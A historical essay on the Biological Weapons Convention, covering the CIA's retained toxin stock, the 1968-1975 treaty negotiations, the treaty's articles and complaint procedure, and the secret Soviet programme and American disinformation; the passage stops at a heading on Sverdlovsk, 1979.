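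The end of production at Pine Bluff was better evidence, because other governments had some chance of noticing if the Army spent years reopening the factory. They had almost no chance of finding a few bottles in a storeroom, and even the American government took five years to find some of its own.

### The toxin in the CIA's vault

The CIA had worked since 1952 with the Special Operations Division at Fort Detrick, a unit that adapted biological agents and toxins for covert use and worked mainly for the Army. By the late 1960s the division also kept various agents for possible use by the CIA, in amounts between 100 milligrams and 100 grams. One was shellfish toxin, which had come out of a search for a better suicide device than the wartime cyanide pill. Gary Powers carried some on his U-2 spy flight over the Soviet Union in May 1960 but did not use it. William Colby, the director of central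 intelligence in 1975, knew of no other occasion when the agency had supplied the toxin for an operation.

The Army was supposed to destroy the CIA's stock in 1970 along with its own. But on 20 May 1975, CIA staff found about 11 grams of shellfish toxin and 8 milligrams of cobra venom in a little-used vault, according to Colby's prepared statement in the Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities* (1976). Their search began after an officer who had no direct part in the Fort Detrick project drew attention to it in late April. Colby had repeatedly told employees to report questionable past activities, but a 1973 search for such activities had missed this one.

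A retired branch chief said that the decision to keep the toxin was his, made after talking to the project officer. It had been expensive and difficult to obtain, and there would be no future source, so he saw no sense in destroying it. The project officer did not remember receiving it. Both men said they had told nobody else, including their immediate superior. When that superior later told the branch chief to have Fort Detrick destroy the CIA's materials, the branch chief passed on the order but left out the toxin, which the CIA already had.

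Richard Helms, the director in 1970, and his deputy for operations both testified that they recalled clear instructions to destroy the stock. But Nathan Gordon, who had headed the agency's chemistry branch until April 1970, testified that nobody had told him of such an instruction from either man. He had dictated a draft memorandum titled "Contingency Plan for Stockpile of Biological Warfare Agents" on 16 February 1970, two days after the toxin announcement. Gordon also said he had accepted 5 grams of shellfish toxin, less than half the amount the search later found.

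Time's *Of Dart Guns and Poisons*, a 1975 article on the hearings, names Gordon as the person who moved the toxin to the CIA's storeroom. Officials had considered other poisons in the storeroom exempt from Nixon's order because the agency did not intend them as general weapons of war. Helms called the episode "an aberration". Nothing in the testimony suggests that Nixon or the heads of the CIA planned to evade the ban, and 11 grams did not affect the military balance. But the agency had allowed only two or three officers at a time to know about the project and had kept few records, so hardly anyone could have noticed that the officers had not fully carried out the order.

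Church overstated the legal breach. He told the hearing that the CIA had kept the poisons for five years after the United States made a solemn international commitment against them. But the Convention opened for signature only in April 1972, and it had been in force for less than eight weeks when the CIA found the toxin. Before it took effect, the officers were disobeying a US presidential order.

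Colby's testimony does not support Wampler's more serious claim that the CIA also kept anthrax and smallpox after the ban. Colby told the committee that, according to Defense Department records, the Special Operations Division had destroyed the rest of the CIA's stock in 1970. Wampler may have confused what Fort Detrick held for the agency before the ban with what remained afterwards. But Colby had no specific accounting for each agent on the list, and the CIA's files had no record confirming the destruction.

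## How the treaty was negotiated and what it says, 1968–1975

### Britain separates biological from chemical weapons

Nixon's decisions bound only the United States. Negotiations on a treaty had begun more than a year earlier in Geneva, at the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament. In the summer of 1968 governments had just completed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many wanted to deal with chemical and biological weapons next.

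The Soviet Union wanted the committee to get every state to comply with the 1925 Geneva Protocol, and criticised the United States for not being a party to it. Britain wanted to go further, but only for biological weapons, and submitted a working paper on 6 August 1968. *CB Disarmament Negotiations, 1920-1970* (1971), a history by the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, reprints the paper in full.

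The British delegation began with the Protocol's faults. Many states had reserved the right to retaliate, the English and French texts differed on which gases they covered, and lawyers disagreed about whether the Protocol bound countries that had not joined. The British argued that even if every country joined, large-scale use would remain a risk as long as states could make the weapons and reply in kind.

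The delegation expected chemical weapons to take much longer to settle. Armies had used them on a large scale, some thought they might need them again, and police forces used tear gas. Biological weapons looked easier because people found them even more abhorrent and because, the delegation wrote, nobody had established that any state had used them. In writing this, the delegation overlooked Japan's biological attacks on Chinese towns in 1940.

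The British admitted that verification in the usual sense "is not possible in either the chemical or the microbiological field". Doctors and vets needed the same organisms that could be used as weapons, and a state could grow them quickly and cheaply in an ordinary or makeshift laboratory. The British thought governments had to choose between an unverified ban and no ban.

The treaty they proposed would have banned all use of biological weapons, production without a peaceful justification, and research aimed at such production. It also had two partial substitutes for inspection. First, health authorities would have access to any research that might arouse suspicion, and this research would be open to international investigation and, as far as security and trade secrets allowed, to the public. Second, if one member had a plausible case against another, a body of experts under the United Nations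 might investigate, and all members would promise to cooperate.

### The British draft of July 1969

Fred Mulley, a minister at the British Foreign Office, presented a full draft treaty in Geneva on 10 July 1969. According to *Chemical and Biological Warfare* in Hansard, the official record of the British Parliament, he said it would ban "not only the use, but also the production and possession" of biological agents. The draft kept the ban on research aimed at weapons but dropped the idea of opening suspicious research to outsiders.

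Mulley proposed two ways to complain. A country that believed it had been attacked with biological weapons could go straight to the UN secretary-general, who would investigate and report to the Security Council. A country that suspected another of making or storing the weapons would have to go to the Council, where the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China could each veto a decision. Mulley also offered a draft resolution in which the Council would ask the secretary-general to prepare for investigations.

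An official in the Foreign Office's disarmament department explained the reasoning in a letter to Meselson on 24 October 1969. No country could veto an investigation of an attack, and the pattern of disease might make the findings fairly conclusive. A government that expected an attack to be investigated would be less likely to use the weapons, and so would have less reason to risk making them. The official conceded that investigations of production might be quite ineffective. A permanent member could veto one, and even if none did, the accused state might destroy the evidence before investigators arrived.

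The plan still depended on the Security Council, because a permanent member could have vetoed the preparatory resolution. But the Council would have voted on it once, before anyone knew which country would be accused.

In the same letter, written a month before Nixon announced his unilateral renunciation, the official thought the moral example of such a step was worth something if no treaty was possible, but called it second best. To the official, the superpowers seemed unlikely to use germs against each other because they had "far more effective ways of committing suicide", and the greater worry was that countries without nuclear weapons would take an interest in a "poor man's bomb". These countries would not sign a treaty unless the superpowers did, so Britain needed American support for its draft as well as an American example.

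That support had been uncertain. The chronology CBW Events cites a press report that criticism of germ warfare had disappeared from the text of a message Nixon sent the committee in July. It also records speculation in Washington that the omission reflected growing American ambivalence. In November Nixon endorsed the draft's principles and said the United States would seek to clarify it "to assure that necessary safeguards are included".

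### The dispute over a joint ban

In September 1969 the Soviet Union and its allies proposed a rival draft that banned chemical and biological weapons together. They submitted it to the UN General Assembly instead of the Geneva committee, which surprised the British government, according to Hansard's *Chemical Warfare Proposed Convention*. For the next eighteen months the negotiators argued mainly about whether to have one treaty or two.

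The Soviet side and many non-aligned countries pointed out that the Protocol covered both kinds of weapon, and that separating them might weaken it. They also expected advances in science to blur the line between biological and chemical agents. Their best argument was that chemical weapons were the more urgent problem. Chemical weapons had killed many people, while most governments thought biological weapons had little military use. Banning only biological weapons might speed up the chemical arms race and even make it look legitimate. American officials took the objection seriously enough to prepare a reply. *Possible Comments on BW* (1970), a set of talking points for a scientist, suggested describing recent advances in molecular genetics and the danger that further weapons work could pose to human life.

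The United States and Britain also claimed that a biological ban would be easier to verify than a chemical one. This was hard to reconcile with the British paper of 1968, which had ruled out verification for both. The claim makes more sense if they meant that an undetected violation of a biological ban would matter less, as American officials later argued.

Several countries looked for a compromise. Sweden concluded in the spring of 1970 that one treaty could cover most activities, although chemicals with civilian uses would need special rules and verification might differ. Morocco proposed a single treaty that would eliminate biological weapons at once and delay the chemical ban until countries agreed on verification. Nepal preferred a biological treaty combined with a moratorium on chemical weapons. In August the committee's twelve non-aligned members declared it essential to keep dealing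 with chemical and biological weapons together. The Soviet Union took this as support for a single treaty, while the United States thought it allowed for two in succession. Argentina, one of the twelve, said the group had not meant to support either side.

SIPRI concluded that it would hardly matter whether there was one treaty or two if governments were confident that a chemical ban would soon follow, but many were not. France warned that a solution for chemical weapons might be "postponed indefinitely", and the Chemical Weapons Convention did not open for signature until 1993. But the United States would not give up its chemical weapons without verification, and in 1970 it expected that problem to take a long time to solve, so a joint treaty would probably have delayed the biological ban by many years as well.

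Britain also broadened its draft during this dispute. The original wording covered agents that infect or infest their victims, which left out toxins. In April 1970, two months after Nixon renounced toxins, Britain told the committee that the treaty should cover them too. Hansard's *Biological Weapons Toxins* shows a member of Parliament citing the American decision as a reason for the change. The British government had already been considering the change, so Nixon's decision may have been only a contributing factor.

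### The Soviet change of position

On 30 March 1971 the Soviet Union and its allies presented a draft that covered only biological weapons and toxins. Guhin told Kissinger the same day, in *Shift in Soviet CBW Arms Control Position at Geneva*, that the draft closely resembled the British one. The Soviet ambassador, Alexei Roshchin, had earlier hinted that the Soviet position might change in this way once the United States ratified the Geneva Protocol. Nixon had promised to seek ratification, and Guhin presumed that the Soviet government expected it soon.

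This was only an outside guess about Soviet motives. The Soviet Union signed the Convention in 1972, but the US Senate did not consent to ratification until December 1974. If prompt ratification had been a firm condition, the delay would have given the Soviet Union reason to back out.

Secretary of State Rogers told Nixon that the Soviet government had moved from propaganda to serious negotiation. In *Negotiation of a Convention Banning Biological Weapons*, Kissinger approved talks based on the Soviet text, which had no article against using biological weapons. The Soviet Union had long argued that the Geneva Protocol already banned their use and that revising it would do harm, which probably explains the omission. Rogers and Kissinger decided not to insist on such an article. They reasoned that a ban on making and possessing the weapons would also prevent their use, so a statement of intent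 in the preamble would be enough. They were much firmer about tear gas and herbicides, and planned to reject any Soviet wording that implied the Protocol covered them.

The British stood to lose more from dropping the article on use, because their draft had tied the secretary-general's investigations to complaints of use. Without that article, the new text omitted the investigations too, and every complaint went to the Security Council. In November 1971 a member of Parliament asked whether the government would try to restore both the article and the investigations. Joseph Godber, a Foreign Office minister, replied that the text was the best available compromise and that reopening it could delay the treaty, according to Hansard (1971).

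The United States and the Soviet Union presented separate but identical drafts on 5 August 1971. The version in *Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Volume E-2, Documents on Arms Control, 1969-1972* has parties undertake "not to" develop or hold the weapons, while the final text has them undertake "never in any circumstances" to do so. Godber said that Britain's main effort that year had been to make the treaty cover use, and that the final draft went a considerable way towards this.

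An article on helping the victims of a violation also returned to the draft just before the talks ended. The Trench's *Meaning of Emergency Assistance* (2018) traces it from the British paper of 1968 through several versions and notes that it had earlier disappeared from the text.

| Provision | British paper, 1968 | British draft, 1969 | US and Soviet drafts, August 1971 | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
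| Use of biological weapons | Banned | Banned | No separate ban | No separate ban |
| Research aimed at weapons | Banned and open to scrutiny | Banned | No separate ban | No separate ban |
| Complaint about an attack | UN experts | Secretary-general | Security Council | Security Council |
| Complaint about production | UN experts | Security Council | Security Council | Security Council |
| Help for a victim | Suggested | If the Security Council finds an attack | None | If the Security Council finds danger from a violation |
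| Routine inspection | None | None | None | None |

### Signature and entry into force

Twelve countries, including Britain, sponsored the final draft of 28 September 1971. The General Assembly approved it on 16 December by 110 votes to none, with one abstention (Tuzmukhamedov 2021). The treaty opened for signature in London, Moscow and Washington on 10 April 1972, and more than 70 states signed within about two weeks.

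The treaty could not take effect until 22 governments had ratified it, including Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States, the three depositaries that keep its official documents. By 1974, 110 countries had signed and about 36 had ratified, but these three still had not.

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee considered the treaty together with the Geneva Protocol. In 1971 it had asked the government to reconsider its view that the Protocol allowed tear gas and herbicides. Fred Iklé gave the government's answer in 1974. In *Statement by the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Iklé)*, he told the senators that President Ford would keep the legal interpretation but was prepared to renounce most first uses of both in war as a matter of policy. The Senate approved the Convention on 16 December 1974. It entered into force on 26 March 1975, when the United States deposited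 its ratification, more than five years after Nixon had renounced the weapons.

### Why the treaty has no inspectors

The British explained the absence of inspectors mainly by the technical difficulty of inspection. Mulley told the committee in July 1969 that a state could secretly produce a militarily significant quantity in "a building the size of a small house or large garage" (quoted in a presentation by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, 2023). He told Parliament that no inspection could rule out illicit manufacture (Hansard, 1969). The Pentagon had reached a similar conclusion in its 1961 study.

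This is a better reason for not promising certainty than for having no checks at all. A country that wanted a usable arsenal might need much more than a garage. The American programme had a research centre, an open-air testing ground and a factory, and visitors could have asked about all three. Sweden suggested in 1970 that watching test areas and the security around them might provide leads. The Foreign Office official who wrote to Meselson had acknowledged that checking a specific charge at one site was much easier than proving that nobody was cheating anywhere. Governments could have asked for declarations of laboratories, or for visits in response to such a charge, without claiming that either would catch every violation.

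SIPRI was then arranging visits to biological laboratories in several countries to study whether outsiders could verify that the laboratories were not making weapons. International supervision also had a precedent in West Germany, which in the 1950s had promised not to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on its territory and had accepted controls by the Western European Union, a defence organisation. But West Germany was a defeated country that wanted to join an alliance, and the superpowers were unlikely to accept similar controls.

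Neither the British nor the American drafts proposed inspections, so the Soviet Union never had to reject them in these negotiations. Later accounts often blame Soviet secrecy for this omission. The Soviet government probably would have refused intrusive inspections, and Western governments no doubt took that into account, but other countries were likely to object too. In November 1969 the British government said that effective inspection would be so intrusive as to be "politically unacceptable to many states", as Hansard's *Geneva Disarmament Committee Draft Treaty* records. Kissinger wrote in 1971 that it would be "extraordinarily intrusive, to us as well as to the USSR".

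Soviet preferences probably had more effect on the complaint procedure. The 1971 Soviet draft sent all complaints to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and the United States accepted that draft as the basis for talks. The absence of checks also suited the Soviet leadership, which intended to keep an offensive programme.

American officials defended the lack of verification mainly by pointing to the weapons' low military value. If cheating brings no military advantage, failing to detect it does little harm. The American representative in Geneva argued that a state could give up biological weapons even if it knew another had kept them, so inspection was unnecessary. But he insisted on verification for chemical weapons, because an attacker who alone had nerve agents could gain an unacceptable advantage. This contrast suggests that low military value was a real reason for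 omitting verification, not just an excuse for failing to get it.

The argument's weakness is that it relied on an American judgment about what the weapons were worth to a country with nuclear arms. Governments without nuclear arms could judge differently. The treaty also had no time limit, but the judgment about military value could change with the science. Iklé himself told the Senate that, without a ban, new developments in biology might encourage secret military competition. If that danger was serious, the treaty also faced a serious risk of undetected cheating.

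Kissinger's memorandum shows how officials combined the technical and military arguments. He reported that all the agencies considered the complaint procedure "the only attainable system and hence adequate for these particular weapons". But the only attainable system could still be inadequate, so the conclusion followed only if the weapons were as useless as the agencies thought.

The last explanation is that a country that has already disarmed has less reason to bargain for checks. The American papers support this. Kissinger and Rogers both thought it useful to bind other countries to a policy the United States had "already adopted unilaterally", and Iklé made the same point to the Senate. The United States would stay disarmed with or without a treaty, so it gave up almost nothing by signing and gained from any restraint by others. In 1969 Nixon had promised to seek "necessary safeguards",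 but by 1971 every agency accepted a text with no inspections. Nixon may have meant something milder than inspection, so this change is at most weak evidence for the explanation.

The American renunciation only partly explains why the treaty lacks inspections. Britain had already left inspection out of its proposal in August 1968, more than a year before the United States renounced anything. There is also no evidence that the Americans wanted inspections but had nothing left to trade for them. The renunciation probably made an unverified treaty easier to accept, but the belief that the weapons were nearly useless had led to the renunciation and would have reduced American interest in inspections anyway.

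Iklé told the senators that the treaty's limited verifiability "should not be misconstrued as a precedent for other arms limitation agreements" that lacked the same special conditions.

### Article I and the general purpose criterion

The finished treaty is short, with a preamble and fifteen articles. In Article I, the central promise, members undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. The article gives two examples of peaceful purposes, "prophylactic" (preventing disease, as vaccines do) and "protective".

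The convention allows a government institute to use anthrax bacteria to make a vaccine for the country's cattle. The institute may also keep a small amount to test a detector that would warn soldiers of an attack, because that purpose is protective.

Suppose they use the same equipment to grow far more of the same bacterium than either task could require. The surplus has no peaceful justification, so the country is in breach even if it has not built any weapons. If the institute instead keeps one small vial to start production at a future weapons factory, the amount would look normal in any laboratory, but the purpose makes it unlawful. A visitor who saw only the freezer could not distinguish this vial from one kept for vaccine work. To tell them apart, the visitor would have to learn about the institute's orders, budget, other projects and staff.

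The second paragraph of Article I bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes or in armed conflict, and does not repeat the allowance for protective purposes. A government can therefore cite defence research to justify a culture more easily than to justify a biological bomb.

In 1968 the British offered three ways to word the ban on production. One banned production for hostile purposes, which would have required proof of intent. Another banned production in quantities incompatible with the promise never to use the weapons. The third banned production on a scale with no independent peaceful justification, and the 1969 draft adopted a version of it. Under this wording, an accuser can point to a mismatch between what a country has and what its peaceful work requires, without first proving hostile intent.

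The negotiators also chose not to list banned organisms. A list would soon have been out of date, and a complete ban on any dangerous organism would have prevented research on vaccines against it. The final text covers toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", so a synthetic toxin has the same legal status as one from a bacterium. The treaty can also apply to organisms discovered or created after 1972.

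The drawback of this flexibility is that the treaty gives no figures for how much of an agent is enough for a vaccine trial or a detector test, and each government makes the first judgment about its own work. The word "protective" causes the most difficulty. SIPRI had already noticed that Britain did not make clear whether a country could develop new biological agents to prepare defences against them. The final text did not settle this, and it dropped the explicit ban on research aimed at weapons. It prohibits "development" but does not define where research ends and development begins.

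The convention has no express ban on use, so it also relies mainly on Article I to prevent it. A country can hardly attack with biological weapons without first making or keeping them, and the promise applies "never in any circumstances", including in retaliation. The preamble states members' determination to exclude the possibility of such use. But the reservations to the Geneva Protocol, under which some states claimed a right to retaliate, remained formally in place. An express ban would have made clear from the start that use violated the convention. Instead, as Tuzmukhamedov notes, later Review Conferences affirmed that any use without a peaceful purpose effectively violates Article I.

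### Destruction, transfer and national laws

Article II gave members nine months from the treaty's entry into force to destroy their weapons and agents or divert them to peaceful purposes. Members did not have to declare their initial stockpiles, invite witnesses or report that they had finished. The United States had announced its destruction programme, but another member could have destroyed only part of its arsenal, or none of it, and there would have been no treaty record to check.

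Article III forbids members to transfer the weapons, directly or indirectly, to "any recipient whatsoever", or to help a state, a group of states or an international organisation acquire them. That phrase seems broad enough to include terrorists and other private groups, although the text does not name them. The Security Council addressed such groups explicitly in a 2004 resolution.

Article IV requires each country to take any necessary measures to prevent prohibited activities on its territory and anywhere else under its control. These can include criminal penalties and export controls. Since the article refers to each country's "constitutional processes" and sets no common standard or deadline, members can meet the obligation in very different ways.

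In Article X, members promise to exchange equipment, materials and information for the peaceful use of biology, including the prevention of disease. This gave countries with little interest in biological weapons a reason to join. It also created a tension with Article III, because much of the equipment can also be used to make weapons. The treaty leaves exporters to decide when a sale counts as cooperation and when it risks assisting a weapons programme.

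Article VIII preserves members' obligations under the Geneva Protocol, and Article IX commits them to negotiate in good faith on chemical weapons. Article XI allows members to propose amendments, which take effect only for the countries that accept them. Article XII provided for a conference five years after entry into force to review how the treaty was working, taking account of new science and technology. Members later held such conferences regularly.

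The treaty has no end date, but Article XIII lets a member leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have put its supreme interests at risk. It must give the other members and the UN Security Council three months' notice and describe the events.

### How a veto stops a complaint

A member that doubts another's conduct can begin with Article V, under which members agree to consult and cooperate to solve problems. They may do so directly or through "appropriate international procedures" within the United Nations. The article does not describe these procedures, set a deadline or give anyone the right to enter a laboratory. At their Review Conferences, members later worked out a formal consultation process.

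Article VI allows any country that has joined the treaty to complain to the Security Council, including when it believes that a permanent member of the Council is secretly producing biological weapons.

1. The accuser has to find the evidence itself. The treaty says a complaint should include all possible evidence, but gives the accuser no means of collecting it on the other country's territory. A country without good intelligence services may have only rumours, and one with good evidence may have to reveal how it got it.
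2. The Council decides whether to discuss the complaint. This is a procedural vote, which needs nine of the fifteen members, and no country can veto it.
3. A member of the Council then proposes an investigation. This is normally a decision of substance, which needs nine votes and no vote against by any permanent member. The accused country votes no, and the proposal fails even if the other fourteen members support it.
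4. The accused country has no further duty to cooperate under Article VI, because that duty applies only to investigations that the Council has begun. Without an investigation, the Council also has no findings to send to the treaty's members.

The UN Charter requires a country to abstain from some Security Council votes on a dispute to which it is a party. But the Council has seldom enforced this rule, and its members can disagree about whether it applies. A permanent member can also veto on behalf of an ally. When the Convention came into force, France and China could already block an investigation under it, even though neither had joined.

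The complaint procedure therefore offers most protection against countries that no permanent member of the Security Council will defend, because the Council could investigate them if enough of its members agreed. No state lodged an Article VI complaint until 2022.

A veto can also block assistance under Article VII. Members promise to help a country that asks for it, but only if the Security Council decides that a violation has put that country in danger. Any government may send doctors or vaccines before that decision. The British draft of 1969 had a similar condition, but it would have let the secretary-general investigate an attack first, so a permanent member could have blocked the Council's response without preventing the investigation.

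After the treaty opened for signature, Britain tried once more to strengthen the complaints procedure. In *Letter Dated 25 April 1972 from the Permanent Representatives*, Kulaga, Crowe and Mojsov (1972), writing for Poland, Britain and Yugoslavia, asked the Security Council to meet. They proposed a resolution declaring the Council ready to consider complaints immediately and to take all necessary measures to investigate them. The Council did not adopt the resolution, which would have left the veto in place. In 1988 the Council and the General Assembly endorsed a procedure under which the secretary-general can investigate alleged chemical or biological attacks. This procedure is separate from the Convention and does not cover secret production.

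## The secret Soviet programme, 1972–1992

### The decision to expand

The Soviet Union signed the Convention on 10 April 1972 and became one of the treaty's three depositaries. A few months earlier, its leaders had approved a large expansion of their biological weapons programme. The programme continued through ratification in 1975 and outlasted the Soviet Union.

*The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), a statement for a congressional hearing, dates the Communist Party Central Committee's approval to the end of 1971. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) places the decision between 1969 and 1971, and quotes a Moscow institute director who dated the first of three governing decrees to 1973. The leadership may have agreed on the plan first and issued detailed orders later, but the Russian government still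 keeps the papers secret.

The fullest history is *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012) by Leitenberg and Zilinskas. They interviewed about a dozen former Soviet weapons scientists and dozens of other people, according to *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of the book by the Federation of American Scientists. Most of what they learned came from people in the programme's civilian branch, where even managers lacked the clearance to know how the leadership made its decisions. Their account of who persuaded whom in Moscow therefore relies partly on hearsay.

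By the late 1960s the existing Soviet programme had military institutes at Kirov, Zagorsk and Sverdlovsk and a testing ground on an island in the Aral Sea, but little influence in the Defence Ministry. Igor Domaradskij, a scientist who later worked in the civilian branch, claimed that the military command had considered closing it. Most of the ministry's highest officials had come to believe, as Nixon's advisers had, that nuclear weapons made biological weapons largely redundant. Soviet biology was also far behind Western biology. Until 1964 Stalin and then Khrushchev had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected modern genetics, and in the early 1970s most Soviet microbiologists still did not understand molecular biology.

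Zilinskas credits two men with the revival. One of them, Yuri Ovchinnikov, was a chemist in his mid-thirties and one of only two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body. He knew Soviet biology was far behind and wanted money to catch up. According to former weapons scientists, he said that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas does not vouch for the quotation, but several of the scientists said that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in weapons and used them to gain power and funds.

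Vladimir Pasechnik, the first scientist to defect from the programme, said that Ovchinnikov had sent a memorandum to the Central Committee in 1970 or early 1971. Ovchinnikov reportedly modelled it on a physicist's 1938 letter urging Stalin to build nuclear weapons. Pasechnik had never read the memorandum and knew its contents only from friends at the Academy of Sciences. The dates imply that Ovchinnikov was promoting genetic engineering when it barely existed, because the experiments that began the field came in 1972 and 1973.

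The other man was General Yefim Smirnov, a military doctor who had run the General Staff's biological weapons directorate since the 1950s. He had to answer the officers who thought his programme useless. He could use genetic engineering to promise better weapons than the ones they had dismissed, and to warn that the Americans might develop them first.

Brezhnev's Politburo usually left the choice of weapons to the military, so Zilinskas concludes that the General Staff probably made the decision once Brezhnev had shown his approval. Zilinskas also suggests that the programme helped Brezhnev at home. Brezhnev was improving relations with the United States, and in 1971 he reportedly assured doubters in the Politburo that "massive military programs" would continue.

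### Biopreparat and the military sites

The secret edict of 1971 created Biopreparat, which appeared to be part of the civilian biotechnology industry. It took its orders from the 15th Directorate, which the General Staff set up to run the new programme under Smirnov. The Soviet Union already had a large industry that grew microbes to make medicines, food supplements and protein, so new laboratories and fermentation plants did not look out of place. A second edict, in 1974, promoted biotechnology throughout medicine, agriculture and industry.

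This disguise worked better than an invented purpose would have, because Soviet biology did need rebuilding and some of the research had civilian purposes. Anyone who asked why the country was building so many biological institutes would have received a true answer that left out the weapons.

Alongside Biopreparat, the ministries of Defence, Agriculture and Health ran their own parts of the programme. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, plus the island. Among the military institutes, Kirov had led the research since the 1950s, Zagorsk worked on viruses, and Sverdlovsk produced agents in bulk inside a base called Compound 19. One group of projects concerned weapons against people, and another those against livestock and crops. Officials gave the programme a higher level of secrecy than nuclear weapons because the Convention was about to make it illegal.

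Estimates of the programme's staff are rough. The Bangor Daily News's *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) gives tens of thousands at the peak. A review of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's book gives as many as 65,000 people "from 1928 to 1992", which could mean the highest number at one time or the total who worked in it over those years. Neither figure is a count of only the people making weapons, because many institutes did both offensive and defensive research, and Biopreparat also did civilian work.

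Estimates of capacity need similar care. Leitenberg describes seven or eight reserve factories that were idle in peacetime but, if ordered to prepare for a major war, could within a year have begun producing thousands of tons of agent in total. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's first deputy head until 1992, claims in his memoir *Biohazard* that the Soviet Union stockpiled hundreds of tons of anthrax and dozens of tons of plague and smallpox. Politburo papers show that officials discussed destroying a stockpile in 1986, so one must have existed, but no public inventory confirms the amounts. Because the agents decay, the reserve factories would have mattered more in a long war than the stockpile.

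Alibek wrote that the stocks were meant for use against the United States and its Western allies. Leitenberg found that Soviet aircraft could not have delivered the weapons to any part of the United States except Alaska. He also found no evidence of a biological warhead for long-range missiles, although others had reported one. He concluded that the targets would have been Europe and China. The scientists he and Zilinskas interviewed had not seen the war plans. Some supposed that commanders would have used the weapons against the survivors of a nuclear war, and many thought the target was China, whose army could draw on a much larger population than the Soviet Union's.

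The programme achieved less than its backers had promised. By 1990 the military had tested thirteen agents with their delivery systems, and scientists had created bacteria that resisted several antibiotics. Yet according to Leitenberg, the weapons in storage still contained only older, genetically unmodified strains.

### Why the American example did not persuade Moscow

Zilinskas thinks Nixon's announcement may have strengthened the case of the Soviet officers who wanted to abandon biological weapons, since the United States had just reached the same judgment about the weapons' military value. They still lost the argument, for reasons that had much to do with Soviet circumstances.

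The American advisers assumed that nuclear weapons would deter any attack on the United States. The Soviet General Staff was less confident in its own deterrent, because it believed the United States was ahead in missile quality, submarines and the command of nuclear forces. In 1969 Soviet troops were also fighting Chinese troops on their border, where using nuclear weapons would have carried large political risks. A secret weapon that could weaken an enemy with a larger population, or slow American recovery after a nuclear war, therefore looked more useful to Soviet leaders than to American ones.

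The two governments were also judging different technologies. Nixon's advisers knew what their arsenal could do and thought it of little use. Ovchinnikov was promising weapons that did not yet exist, so no field trial could show that they would fail.

Many Soviet officials may not have believed that the Americans had stopped. Former weapons scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that they had all attended briefings by the KGB, the security service, where they heard that the United States was still developing biological weapons. Some found this a crude appeal to patriotism. In the version that circulated, the Americans had closed or converted their military laboratories but moved the work to universities and private companies.

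American openness could do little to disprove that story, because officials could show visitors a few converted rooms but not every laboratory in the country. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a group of four officials through former weapons laboratories that the United States was turning over to cancer research. He complained afterwards about the "superficiality" of the visit.

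Suspicious readers could also point to American publications. In 1970 a journal of the US Army's staff college published an article on hypothetical weapons that would harm some ethnic groups more than others. In the Soviet Union such an article would almost always have meant that the government approved of the idea, and Zilinskas thinks Soviet officers probably read it that way. In 1977 two retired Soviet generals claimed in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the United States had long been working on "genetic weapons". But their two examples concerned research in the 1960s, when the American programme was still running, so they were not evidence that the work continued after Nixon ended it.

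It is unclear how far up the belief went. Zilinskas thinks the heads of the intelligence services must have known that the American programme had ended. But military intelligence often exaggerated American strength, which helped the generals get funding, and people lower down would have found its reports hard to dispute.

Soviet disbelief that the Americans had stopped may also have mattered less than it seems, because officials who already wanted the weapons could justify building them whatever they believed. If they thought the Americans were cheating, they had a reason to match them, and if they thought the Americans had stopped, they could gain weapons that no opponent was preparing for. Zilinskas lists technological surprise among the programme's military attractions. More convincing proof of American good faith would have had most influence on officials who were still undecided.

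### American disinformation

Some of the evidence for a continuing American programme came from the US government. According to Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former CIA analyst, American intelligence used agents to pass false reports to Moscow that the United States was keeping a secret biological weapons programme despite Nixon's renunciation (*Polyakov's Run*, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2000). One of these agents was Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer secretly working for the United States. Garthoff noted that the Soviet leadership stepped up its own work at about the time it received the reports.

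In a related operation, which mainly concerned nerve gas, the FBI arranged in 1959 for an American sergeant named Cassidy to attract the interest of a Soviet naval attaché. For two decades, Cassidy passed on what the FBI gave him. According to Lobster's *Cold War Stories*, Garthoff told a conference at Princeton that the operation might have spurred the Soviet Union to produce deadlier chemical and biological agents.

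According to Leitenberg, who calls the scheme "incomprehensibly foolish", the FBI and the Army began in 1965 to mislead the Soviet Union about chemical and biological research. After November 1969 they also sent messages through a double agent about a covert offensive biological programme, without telling other parts of the government. The National Security Council and the CIA found out in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

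The timing is the best evidence that the deception had an effect. The false reports reached Moscow in the same years that Ovchinnikov and Smirnov were making their case, and supported their main claim. Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote in their book that the deception may have led to the huge growth of the Soviet anthrax programme.

The best evidence that a false report did not play a decisive role predates the renunciation. Garthoff found a reference in a Soviet archive index to a decree of 17 August 1967 that ordered preparations to match the American chemical and biological programme, but he could not obtain the decree itself. If the reference is accurate, Soviet leaders were already responding to a real programme and did not need a false report to prompt them.

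In 2014 Leitenberg concluded that the deception had not influenced the decision to violate the Convention. He noted that Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992 never mention the deception, that Soviet intelligence never located the supposed American programme, and that his interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists supported his conclusion. The omission from the papers is weak evidence, since officials discussing how to hide the Soviet programme in the late 1980s had little reason to revisit its origins. Failure to find an American programme would not have reassured anyone who expected it to be well hidden. The interviews are stronger evidence, although Brezhnev, Ovchinnikov and Smirnov had all died by the end of 1989.

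Ovchinnikov's ambitions and the General Staff's fears are enough to explain the expansion. The false reports probably gave its supporters another argument and may have increased anthrax production in particular. They also undermined American policy, because Nixon had hoped other countries would follow his renunciation of biological weapons while two of his own agencies were telling the Soviet Union that it was false.

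### Sverdlovsk, 1979

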